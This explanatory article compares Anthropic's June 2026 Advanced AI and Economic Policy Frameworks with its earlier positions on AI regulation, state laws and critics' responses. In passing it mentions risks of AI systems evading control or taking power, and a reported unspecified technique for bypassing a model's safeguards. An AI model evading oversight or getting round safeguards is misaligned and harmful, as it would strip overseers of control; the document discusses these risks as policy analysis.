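# Anthropic's June 2026 policy frameworks compared with its earlier policy positions

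## The two June 2026 documents and the record behind them

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Since 2023 it has told governments how it thinks they should regulate companies like itself, through testimony, letters on particular bills and its own proposals. On 10 June 2026 it published two more proposals. The Advanced AI Framework deals with catastrophic risks from the most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons. The Economic Policy Framework deals with AI's effects on work and what the US government should do as unemployment rises.

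Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that the ideas went "far beyond" anything Washington was then seriously considering. It is harder to say how far they depart from Anthropic's earlier requests, because those requests changed over three years and did not all have the same standing.

### What Anthropic published on 10 June 2026

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, Dario Amodei, accompanied the frameworks. He argues that AI now advances much faster than legislatures act, and that the disclosure rules Anthropic had backed until then are no longer enough. He also discusses subjects outside both frameworks, including drug approval, domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and export controls on chips. On the page that launched the economic proposal, Anthropic pledged $350 million for policy research and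 a fellowship programme.

Anthropic (2026) wrote the Advanced AI Framework mainly for the US federal government. The first part sets out duties for very large developers, defined by the computing power used for their models and by their AI revenue or research spending. These developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could amplify the other three. They would publish the results, engage an independent evaluator, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. A government agency could seek fines, and Anthropic offers several designs for a further power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. Congress would override state law only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes. The second part covers public defences against biological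 and cyber attacks, such as screening synthetic DNA orders and fixing software flaws faster.

Anthropic (2026) starts its Economic Policy Framework with measures it considers useful in any future: better statistics on AI and work, a small government unit to interpret them, and unemployment insurance systems that can cope with a sudden rise in claims. The remaining proposals depend on how high unemployment rises. At about 5%, Anthropic recommends investment accounts for all Americans and smaller measures such as training grants. At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and support government rules that slow job displacement. For unemployment above historical peaks, it lists possible taxes and forms of redistribution, including universal basic income, but writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Brookings, a Washington research institute, described Anthropic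 as the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework.

### The earlier positions, by date

- June 2023: Anthropic, in *Charting a path to AI accountability*, asked a US agency to make outside red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) a condition of releasing advanced systems.
- 25 July 2023: Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests before release.
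- 25 March 2024: Anthropic, in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), predicted that some form of outside testing would become a legal requirement for wide deployment.
- 23 July 2024: Anthropic (2024) offered to support SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk, if legislators sharply narrowed the state's power to act before any harm.
- 21 August 2024: Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Newsom vetoed it the following month.
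- October 2024: Anthropic, in *The case for targeted regulation*, urged governments to act within eighteen months through transparency, incentives for good safety practice, and simple rules.
- 6 March 2025: Anthropic (2025) asked the White House to build the government's own capacity to test models for national security risks.
- 7 July 2025: Anthropic, in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), proposed disclosure duties for the largest developers and warned against rigid government standards.
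- 8 September 2025: Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, a California disclosure bill, while saying that it would prefer federal rules.
- 14 October 2025: Anthropic, in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), presented nine groups of economic ideas for three scenarios, without adopting them as its own.
- 2025 and early 2026: by Amodei's account, Anthropic helped to pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, two further state laws on frontier AI.

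Amodei counted Illinois's SB 315 among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass, but *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it only on 6 July 2026. The newest of the three state laws was therefore still unsigned when the June frameworks came out.

Most of this record concerns frontier regulation, so the Economic Policy Framework has far fewer earlier positions to compare it with than the Advanced AI Framework does. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei gave AI's effects on employment a single sentence. Before October 2025, Anthropic's fullest discussion of the economy was the last part of its White House submission, which mainly asked for better data. Anthropic also started two economic research programs in 2025, though neither is a request to government. The Economic Index, launched in February,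 tracks how people use Claude across occupations, and the Economic Futures Program, which followed later that year, gives grants to outside researchers.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. "Most capable" is hard to write into a statute, so legislators usually go by the amount of computing used to train a model. This is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Anthropic's June proposal starts at 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic concedes that compute is a rough measure of danger. When it endorsed SB 53, it warned that a compute threshold might miss some powerful models. In June it added that training a dangerous model may take less compute over time, in which case a threshold based on capabilities could make more sense.

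A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. SB 1047 called these frameworks "safety and security protocols", and Anthropic's July 2025 proposal used the term "Secure Development Framework". Anthropic's own framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023. Under what Anthropic calls the policy's "if-then" structure, the company must apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a defined level of capability. Unless a law requires it, such a policy is voluntary, and the company can rewrite it.

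The safety framework describes a procedure. A system card, which developers publish with the model it covers, reports what tests they ran, what the model can do and where it falls short. In June Anthropic also asked for a periodic risk report, which would cover all of a developer's models together and estimate the danger that remains after safeguards.

Pre-harm enforcement is legal action against a developer before any damage has occurred. For example, if a company's safety plan includes no serious test of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the state can sue over the plan even if nobody has misused the model. In July 2024, Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. The state would leave the content of the plan to the company, and after a catastrophe a court would consider the plan's quality in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic argued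 that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. The obvious drawback of deterrence is that penalties come after the catastrophe. Anthropic's amendments still allowed early action against companies that published no plan or lied about one, and in cases of imminent catastrophic risk.

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or courts can infer preemption where federal law covers a subject so fully that it leaves the states no room to legislate. This matters here because the binding US rules that Anthropic has helped to pass are state laws, and a broad federal statute could override them.

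### How much weight each text carries

These texts commit Anthropic to different degrees. Anthropic chose both the subject and the wording of its own proposals, such as the July 2025 transparency framework and the two June documents, so they are the best evidence of what it wants. They are not bills, however. Amodei calls the Advanced AI Framework "a legislative proposal", but it only outlines provisions, and a legislature would have to write the statutory text.

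Anthropic's commitment also varies within that document. It writes that it is more confident about some parts than others, and it lists the duties on disclosure, evaluation and security as "recommended" but the methods for blocking unsafe models as "possible approaches". The accompanying texts use stronger language. Anthropic promises regulatory authority "with teeth" on the launch page, and Amodei writes that a release "should be blocked or reversed" if a model fails to meet high safety standards. Where the three texts differ in force, the framework is the safer guide to what Anthropic is asking legislators to enact.

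A letter on a bill is a response to someone else's draft, so it shows what Anthropic would accept in a particular negotiation, and an objection in it may concern the drafting more than the principle. In the July 2024 letter on SB 1047, a state policy lead promised Anthropic's support only if legislators adopted every amendment. In the August letter, which Amodei signed, Anthropic weighed the amended bill and expressed uncertainty about the result, but did not ask Newsom to sign it. Anthropic has since described its view of the bill in several ways. In October 2024 it said it had been "positive about it overall". In September 2025 it wrote of "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and in June 2026 Amodei recalled "mixed feelings". The two letters are better evidence of the 2024 position than any of these recollections. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 likewise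 doesn't show everything it wanted at the time, since the same post listed ways to strengthen the bill.

Testimony and replies to government requests fall in between. Anthropic speaks for itself in them, but to an audience with its own goals. The March 2025 submission answered a request for ideas on a White House plan for American dominance in AI, and it focused on national security and prosperity. It did not repeat the 2023 call for tests that models must pass, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic had changed its mind, since the setting gave it reasons to stress other things.

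Amodei published his essay in his own name on his personal website, but he speaks for the company where he describes "our proposal". The essay is the fullest account of why Anthropic changed its requests, but not every idea in it is company policy. For instance, neither framework includes his suggestion that people facing government action should have access to AI as capable as the government's.

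The October 2025 economic post is the weakest evidence of Anthropic's earlier positions. Anthropic stated that the proposals "don't necessarily represent Anthropic's own policy positions" and credited most of them to outside economists and policy researchers. However, it said it had long advocated faster permits for data centres and power lines, and it said in its own voice that taxes on AI use deserved serious study. Where the post presented a measure, such as training grants, as somebody else's idea and Anthropic recommended it in June, the recommendation is a new position.

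### Four verdicts

A comparison between a June provision and an earlier position has four possible verdicts. The June text goes *further* where Anthropic asks for a new duty, power or public programme, or a stronger version of one it had asked for before, as with the half-yearly risk report. The verdict is *the same* where the substance has not changed, even if the name has. For example, Anthropic asked California in July 2024 to give developers 15 days to report safety incidents, and it proposes 15 days again in June 2026.

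The June text goes *less far* where Anthropic weakens or drops an earlier request. In 2023, for example, Anthropic wanted developers to register large training runs with the government before starting them, but the Advanced AI Framework contains no such duty. A position is *reversed* when Anthropic now asks for something it opposed, or opposes something it asked for. In July 2024, Anthropic wanted California to remove contractors from the bill's whistleblower provisions, arguing that the language could cover even food vendors. In June 2026, it asks that developers give contractors, as well as employees, an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

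The Advanced AI Framework does not mention chip export controls, which Anthropic pressed for in 2025, but Anthropic's policy page still lists them among its priorities. An omission therefore counts as *less far* only if the missing item falls within the June document's subject and Anthropic has not continued to ask for it elsewhere.

How new the June 2026 position looks can also depend on which earlier text it is compared with. A government power to block a model clearly goes further than the July 2025 transparency proposal. It looks much less new beside the 2023 testimony, in which Amodei suggested that the law should require models to pass tests before deployment, and the looser designs offered in June may even require less than he suggested then.

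## Four readings of the change

Anthropic says new evidence of danger led it to move from disclosure rules in 2025 to a possible blocking power in 2026. Some writers on AI safety think the proposals still don't go far enough to meet that danger. Critics led by the investor David Sacks think Anthropic is protecting its own position, and several policy analysts worry most about what a government would do with the power. These views can overlap. Someone can think Anthropic is sincere but its proposals are too weak, or think the proposals are sensible as written but not trust a president to use the power.

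### Anthropic's account: the evidence changed

Amodei starts by arguing that new technologies are hard to regulate, because regulators often lack the information to make good trade-offs and the effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic already thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or might act on its own in ways that threatened humanity, but it was less clear how these risks would appear or how to test for and reduce them. He concludes, as Anthropic did in its 2024 objections to SB 1047, that an early law might have enforced the wrong precautions.

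His evidence is Anthropic's experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He writes that when the company commits to a fixed list of requirements for future models, items that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were never on the list. He gives no data for the 95% figure, which reads as an illustration. His point is that a company can correct its own policy much more easily than a legislature can correct a statute.

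Disclosure was meant to get around this problem. Developers would publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use that evidence to write narrow rules for whichever dangers had become clear. On this reading, the 2025 transparency laws were always meant as a first stage.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, ended that stage. It could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, recounts that Anthropic shared it only with selected partners for fear of misuse. Amodei writes that the model proved "beyond doubt" that AI models now matter to national strategy. He therefore compares frontier models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and bases his proposed regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He thinks stronger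 measures may become necessary if models come to resemble nuclear materials, but he does not propose them yet, for the same reason he thinks binding rules were premature in 2024.

Even Anthropic's opponents came to accept part of this. *Leviathan Waking*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, reports that Sacks at first suggested Anthropic was crying wolf about Mythos. Within weeks Sacks was arguing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that in June Sacks said a technique for bypassing the safeguards on Anthropic's next model, Fable 5, could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic considered the technique minor, but by then both sides were treating AI-assisted hacking as a real problem.

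The account is weaker on risks other than cyber operations. Mythos is evidence about cyber operations, but the Advanced AI Framework also covers biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Amodei says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks may not be far behind. Rules on those three look early by his own test, that legislators should wait until the form of a risk is clear. His best answer is that Congress can take several years to act, so waiting for equally clear evidence on each risk would be too late. Mythos also has little bearing on unemployment, and the Economic Policy Framework rests on a forecast about jobs.

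Amodei gives a second, more political reason for Anthropic's modest earlier proposals. He writes that transparency laws, chip export controls and data collection were not enough, but "they have felt like all that was possible". If politics was the constraint, Anthropic may have wanted more all along, and its beliefs may have changed less than its requests. His 2023 testimony supports this reading, because he suggested mandatory tests to senators when, by his later account, it was unclear how best to test.

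### Safety-minded critics: useful, but behind the danger

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, discussed the essay and both frameworks in *AI #173*, published the following week on his blog, thezvi. He called the policies "all net useful on the margin" and was grateful that Anthropic had spelled out the details. He supported nearly all the public defences against biological and cyber attack, many of which he thought governments should have built long ago.

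Mowshowitz's complaints are mostly about omissions. Anthropic names four risks but includes no catch-all category for unforeseen dangers. He argues that fines need to be very large if they are the regulator's main enforcement tool. He considers loss of control and automated research the biggest risks, yet for these Anthropic offers no worked-out public defences, only promising directions and further research. He wants at least a system that looks for such behaviour, with "stop it" as the default response. He also objects that the proposals ignore models that companies use internally.

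Mowshowitz's underlying complaint is that Amodei's remedies don't match his forecast. Amodei expects that another year or two of progress will probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but he recommends wage insurance, faster drug approvals and a domestic ban on autonomous weapons. Mowshowitz thinks most of this suits a world in which AI is a fairly ordinary technology. When Amodei discusses seizures of power, he means by people using AI, while Mowshowitz is more worried about AI systems taking power themselves.

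Nate Soares of MIRI, a Berkeley institute that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, was harsher. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares wrote that Amodei was "back to softpedaling" after a franker Anthropic post. He probably meant a 4 June post that, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, called for an option to slow AI development. Soares counted a single throwaway line on loss of control in the new essay. That is a slight undercount, because Amodei also mentions autonomy risks and a possible future "threat to humanity", but four of the essay's five sections are mainly about other things. Soares thinks such hedging harms the public by keeping it calm. In his view, AI executives who believe their technology is dangerous should visibly act like it, and hedging has not even won them allies in Washington.

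Helen Toner, a Georgetown researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued that checks between a finished model and its release could easily be rushed, because companies are under pressure to launch quickly. She told Axios, for *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), that it would be better to assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. Axios noted that Amodei had just proposed something close to this. The Advanced AI Framework includes a risk report every six months, but the more detailed system cards still accompany releases.

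The critics' best argument is that, on Amodei's own timetable, the "country of geniuses" might arrive before the first outside review. Congress would first have to pass a law, and developers would then have six months to engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic calls the measures "necessary first steps" and argues that waiting for perfect policy would leave governments with none during a critical period. That is a good reason to pass the framework, but it doesn't answer Soares's complaint about how urgently Anthropic describes the danger.

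### The charge of self-interest

Sacks had already made this accusation on 14 October 2025, when he was the White House's adviser on AI. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that hurt start-ups. He repeated the charge on 11 June 2026, the day after the frameworks came out, and remarked on how many people now agreed with him.

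The argument is that Anthropic can afford testing, outside evaluation, security and reporting, but a challenger may not be able to, because much of the cost is the same for a small developer as for a large one. On this view, frightening forecasts persuade legislators to impose the costs anyway. The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* applied this argument to the June essay, saying that only rich companies could pay for independent testing and that restrictions on open-source models would hurt smaller firms.

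*David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* (Newcomer and Dotan, 2026) describes and rejects the further charge that the warnings advertise the product even if no law ever passes, because companies want to buy models that sound powerful enough to alarm governments. The writer Cal Newport argued, with Sacks's endorsement, that if AI companies believed what they said, they would stop building and lobby to make their rivals stop too.

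By August 2026 Sacks had added an argument that does not depend on Anthropic's motives. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks predicted an AI agency would resemble the state offices that license American drivers, with models waiting for approval while China moved ahead. Sacks added that his side considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on identifying AI-generated content, and that many regulated industries remain competitive.

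Anthropic's plan to go public strengthened the suspicion. On 1 June 2026, nine days before publishing the frameworks, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft paperwork for a public share offering. It had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai suggests that when Amodei lists the state laws Anthropic helped to pass, he is showing investors the company's early advantage in compliance.

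The timing is weak evidence, however. President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, and Anthropic released Fable 5 just before the essay appeared, so Anthropic had other reasons to publish a policy proposal that week. Sacks's original accusation came more than seven months before the filing, and Anthropic's first call for mandatory testing almost three years before it. A company trying to attract shareholders also has a reason not to propose a power that could halt sales of its main product.

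Anthropic has answered the charge several times. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a long rebuttal that month, and Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman had defended the company. Amodei's fullest reply came in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker claimed to have heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to design rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, for example by exempting developers below a certain revenue or training budget, as Kahn reports. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic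 power, but attributed this to the cost of computing.

For start-ups, the exemptions are a strong reply. The June duties apply only to a developer that crosses the compute threshold and also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Few start-ups do. The reply is weaker for a well-funded challenger about to meet those conditions, or for a large company that publishes its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Anthropic could comply with an order to restrict a released model by switching off access, but a company that has published its weights can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded. The framework contains no special provision for that case.

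### The worry about state power

Two days after Anthropic published the frameworks, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and a related, restricted model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. Most of the arguments about government power date from the following week, so they are responses to this order at least as much as to Anthropic's text.

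Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, both free-market organisations, had already opposed formal licensing of AI models. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, published in Out of Control on 14 June, they argued that the unexplained order was worse. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is slow, but companies at least know it has an approval process. Under arbitrary orders, they argued, developers would hold back useful models because they could not tell what might provoke officials. They also suspected that the episode could help Anthropic, because the government had now set a precedent for blocking a model, and Anthropic could offer pre-release licensing as the reasonable replacement once the controls proved unsustainable.

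Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, was less hostile to a formal system. In Hyperdimensional on 16 June, he separated questions of fairness, which he thinks elected politicians handle tolerably well, from technical judgements such as the seriousness of a flaw in a model's safeguards. Officials had made that judgement with little time, little technical context and existing prejudices against the company. By contrast, when the FDA rejects a drug, it must rely on statutory grounds and explain its decision in writing, and the manufacturer can appeal, eventually to a court. Ball wants Congress to bind the government as well as the industry, though he doesn't want an FDA for AI. He would let competing private bodies make the technical assessments under public supervision. Amodei's essay includes nearly the same arrangement as one of two options for evaluating models.

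Frazier, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute on 13 June, judged the order against principles of the rule of law: companies should know the rules in advance, officials should act only with clear authority, and the government should treat like cases alike. On the last point, he noted that other developers offered models with advanced cyber abilities and had apparently received no such letter. The left-leaning Center for American Progress shared the concern, objecting that Trump had taken control of model releases in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. It also pointed to his record of retaliation against enemies.

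Much of this criticism supports Anthropic's position more than it undermines it. Before the order, Amodei had asked for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and afterwards Anthropic repeated that any blocking power needs a fair and transparent statutory process. Rozenshtein observes that the order was presumably not what Amodei had in mind. Chilson and Thierer are the exception, since they would oppose even an orderly licensing system. A harder problem for Anthropic is that written safeguards might not restrain an administration determined to punish a company. Mowshowitz, who wants more regulation, doubts that they would. Trump's order of 2 June had stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing, but Anthropic needed a licence ten days later.

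### Where the readings part

The motives behind the June documents may never be settled. The disagreements that the texts and the record can help to settle are about what Anthropic proposed:

- **What is new in the duties?** If they mostly write Anthropic's existing practice into law, they cost it less than its rivals, as Sacks's theory predicts. Even then, a statute would stop Anthropic from weakening its own policy whenever it liked.
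- **Is the power to block real?** Amodei's argument from changed evidence needs one, because he says that disclosure no longer suffices. Yet Anthropic presents blocking as a set of options and allows legislators to begin with something lighter. The more discretion those options give an agency, the stronger the objections from Ball and Frazier become.
- **Does it reach internal use?** Mowshowitz says that Anthropic ignores models used only inside a company. The text needs checking both for a duty to report on such models and for any power to restrict them.
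- **Are states left free?** A company that wanted one convenient national rulebook would normally ask Congress to sweep state laws away. Narrow preemption would therefore count against the simplest version of the self-interest theory, though Sacks already blames Anthropic for the state laws themselves.
- **Does the economic plan commit Anthropic to anything?** On Anthropic's *Policy* page the company calls it an "initial framework". Mowshowitz finds least detail in the part on the highest unemployment, which is the outcome that Amodei's own forecast makes most worrying. A real commitment would name a measure, say when it should start and say who should pay for it.

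## What developers would have to publish, and which developers

By June 2026, California already required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, release test results with new models and report serious incidents. Most of the disclosure duties in the Advanced AI Framework therefore have a precedent in state law, Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, or both. The main exception is the half-yearly risk report. On several details, Anthropic asked for less than the state laws it had supported.

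Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* (July 2025) is a two-page outline with no figures for company size. California's SB 53 is a full statute, in force since 1 January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the complete wording in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

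The amendment brought New York's law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators adopted California's revenue test for the largest developers. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size: a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The table uses the amended text from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

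| | Anthropic, July 2025 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size thresholds | A mix of compute, computing cost, test performance, revenue and R&D. Figures floated separately: about $100m revenue, or about $1bn R&D or capital spending | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require over $500m gross annual revenue | Same as California | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, and either over $500m annual AI revenue or over $1bn annual AI R&D |
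| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful autonomous action | Help with the same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Same as California | Biological weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; automated R&D that could amplify the other three |
| Safety framework | Public; in place before deployment | Public; ten required topics; yearly review; reasons for material changes within 30 days | Same as California | Public; four required topics, plus a general account of security |
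| System card | For each new model or substantial new capability | Equivalent report for each new or substantially modified model | Same as California | For generally available models with materially greater capability or weaker safeguards in a listed risk |
| Risk report | None | No public report; summaries on internal use go to the state, every three months by default | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Public, at least every six months |
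| Certification | Public, plus confirmation before deployment | None | None; a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | Yearly, to a government agency |
| Incident deadline | None | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule | 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Framework describes employees' channels and protection from retaliation | Protection and an anonymous channel for employees who work on serious safety risks | No provision | Anonymous channel for employees and contractors; no retaliation for good-faith reports |
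| Penalties | Civil penalties for material violations; 30 days to correct them first | Up to $1m per violation | Up to $1m, then up to $3m for each later violation | Civil penalties that rise with repeat violations and with global revenue; no figure |

### Which companies the rules would reach

The July 2025 figures were tentative. Anthropic called them examples that it had discussed internally, and asked start-ups to comment. It put "or" between the revenue and spending figures, but didn't say whether exceeding either one would be enough for a developer to be covered or whether legislators should choose between them.

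A law with the $100 million revenue cutoff floated in July 2025 would apply to a developer with $200 million in annual revenue and $300 million in research spending, provided its model was also powerful enough. A law that used only the $1 billion spending test would not. Under the June 2026 proposal, the developer meets neither financial test, so it would have no duties however powerful its model was.

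California and New York have a lighter tier of rules for such a company, which Anthropic's June proposal lacks. If the company trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it counts as a frontier developer, though not a "large" one. It must report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. This tier is weak because neither state's act sets a civil penalty for a smaller developer that breaks these rules.

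Both state laws would exempt a developer with $600 million in revenue whose largest model took 3×10²⁵ FLOP to train, because that is less than a third of their compute threshold. The same model is at three times the June proposal's threshold, so the developer would have to meet every requirement in the framework if more than $500 million of its revenue came from AI. It is unclear whether the July 2025 proposal would have covered this developer, because Anthropic never specified a compute threshold for that proposal. Two months later, Anthropic called California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP "an acceptable starting point", which would have exempted the developer.

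California counts the gross revenue of a company and its affiliates, whatever they sell. A retailer that trained a very large model as a sideline would therefore count as a large developer there, but Anthropic's June rules would not cover it unless it also earned $500 million from AI or spent $1 billion on AI research. The June rules would cover a laboratory with a $2 billion research budget and no product because of its spending, though neither state would count it as a large developer.

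Anthropic probably raised its revenue threshold more because California lawmakers had raised theirs than because its own thinking had changed. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a $100 million revenue test in July 2025, the same figure Anthropic had suggested nine days before the hearing. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53*, lists the increase to $500 million among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents. New York then adopted the $500 million threshold, and so did Anthropic, although Anthropic counts only AI revenue.

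Anthropic's position changed more clearly on the compute threshold. In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) wanted a state agency to be able to raise the bill's thresholds (10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs) so that the law would cover fewer models over time, but did not ask for a power to lower them. In June 2026 it proposed a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the bill's, and a yearly review that could tighten or loosen the criteria.

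Anthropic's 2026 position goes further than its earlier one on compute and less far on revenue. This fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic wants to burden small challengers. A company with $200 million in revenue would face a lighter burden than under the 2025 figures, and the lower compute threshold only affects companies that already have large AI revenues or research budgets.

### The risks that developers must test for

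In June 2026 Anthropic added offensive cyber operations and automated research to the risks it had listed in July 2025. It kept biological weapons and loss of control but dropped chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. As recently as December 2025, it had still included those three in its requests for a federal law. The June framework doesn't explain the omission, except to say that the list is for harms that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible with frontier AI in the near term.

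Developers would still have to report incidents involving the omitted weapons, because Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, if a model gave expert help to someone who then released a nerve agent and killed hundreds of people, the developer would have to report the incident. But it would not have to test the model for help with chemical weapons beforehand, or discuss that risk in its system card or risk report, because those duties cover only the four listed risks. On chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, the June proposal would therefore require less than Anthropic recommended in 2025 and less than both state laws require now.

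Anthropic's proposal fills a gap in SB 53's coverage of cyberattacks. The law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if a model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The draft that the Assembly committee considered in July 2025 also covered a model's ability to assist in an attack, but legislators dropped those words. An attack in which people direct a model step by step may therefore fall outside the law. Anthropic's phrase "offensive cyber operations" has no such limit, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the danger of human misuse. If Congress copied California's definition of catastrophic risk word for word, however, developers might still not have to report harm from an attack that people directed.

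Neither state law mentions automated research. Anthropic took the category, and some of the wording, from version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which describes AI that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The worry is that such a system could improve AI so fast that the other dangers would arrive before anyone had prepared for them. Anthropic set its own threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. The June proposal includes no such number, so each developer would decide how to measure the risk.

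### What the documents would have to contain

What Anthropic would require in a safety framework barely changed between July 2025 and June 2026. A developer would have to name the models, explain how it evaluates and reduces each risk, identify a responsible officer and describe how it can revise the document. California requires more, with ten topics that include use of outside assessors, internal governance and incident response. Anthropic's June text includes some of these elsewhere as separate duties.

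California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. For example, a developer that stopped running a test it had promised to run before every release would have a month to explain the change in public. New York also has the 30-day rule. Anthropic's federal proposal would require only that the framework describe the procedure for making changes, so this is another point on which the proposal is weaker than both laws.

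Anthropic's June section on transparency would require a system card only for a model released for general access that is materially more capable in a listed risk than the developer's earlier models, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one. A developer could therefore release a smaller, cheaper model without a card. This requirement is narrower than the section's introduction, which says that developers should publish a card "whenever they release a covered model or add a major new capability", wording close to the 2025 proposal.

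Under the June proposal, a developer could also give a dangerous model to selected customers without first publishing a report on it. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to selected customers. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, except when access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A release to partners who use the model to find flaws in their own software probably counts as deployment. The June proposal's risk report would eventually cover such a model, because it extends to everything the developer serves outside the company, but the report could come up to six months after the release.

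When a developer must publish a card, Anthropic asks for somewhat more detail than it did in 2025. Besides test methods and results, the developer would describe how the model is meant to behave, how it behaved, and whether its release changes any earlier risk assessment. Anthropic had already said when it endorsed SB 53 that the law should require more detail about tests and safeguards, and the 2026 proposal makes that request firmer.

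The risk report is the largest addition, and it is useful when something changes between releases. Suppose a developer releases a model in July with safeguards that seem to stop it from helping with biological weapons, and in October outsiders find a reliable way around them. The developer does not have to publish a new system card, because it has released nothing new, but its next risk report would have to reassess the remaining danger.

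Each report would summarise what the developer's models can do in each risk category and how that has changed. It would also describe the threats the developer tracks and the measures against each, and estimate the remaining risk. Anthropic says the public version should let a reader follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who had all the developer's information. Neither California nor New York requires developers to publish anything comparable. The summaries that developers send to the two states cover only risks from internal use, and both states keep them confidential.

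Developers could still redact these documents, on slightly different terms. In July 2025 Anthropic would have let them withhold "confidential business information", a category much wider than trade secrets. It dropped that exemption in June 2026. But it had also wanted developers to justify each redaction briefly, and now asks them only to note the redaction's nature. It no longer asks them to keep old versions of the safety framework for five years.

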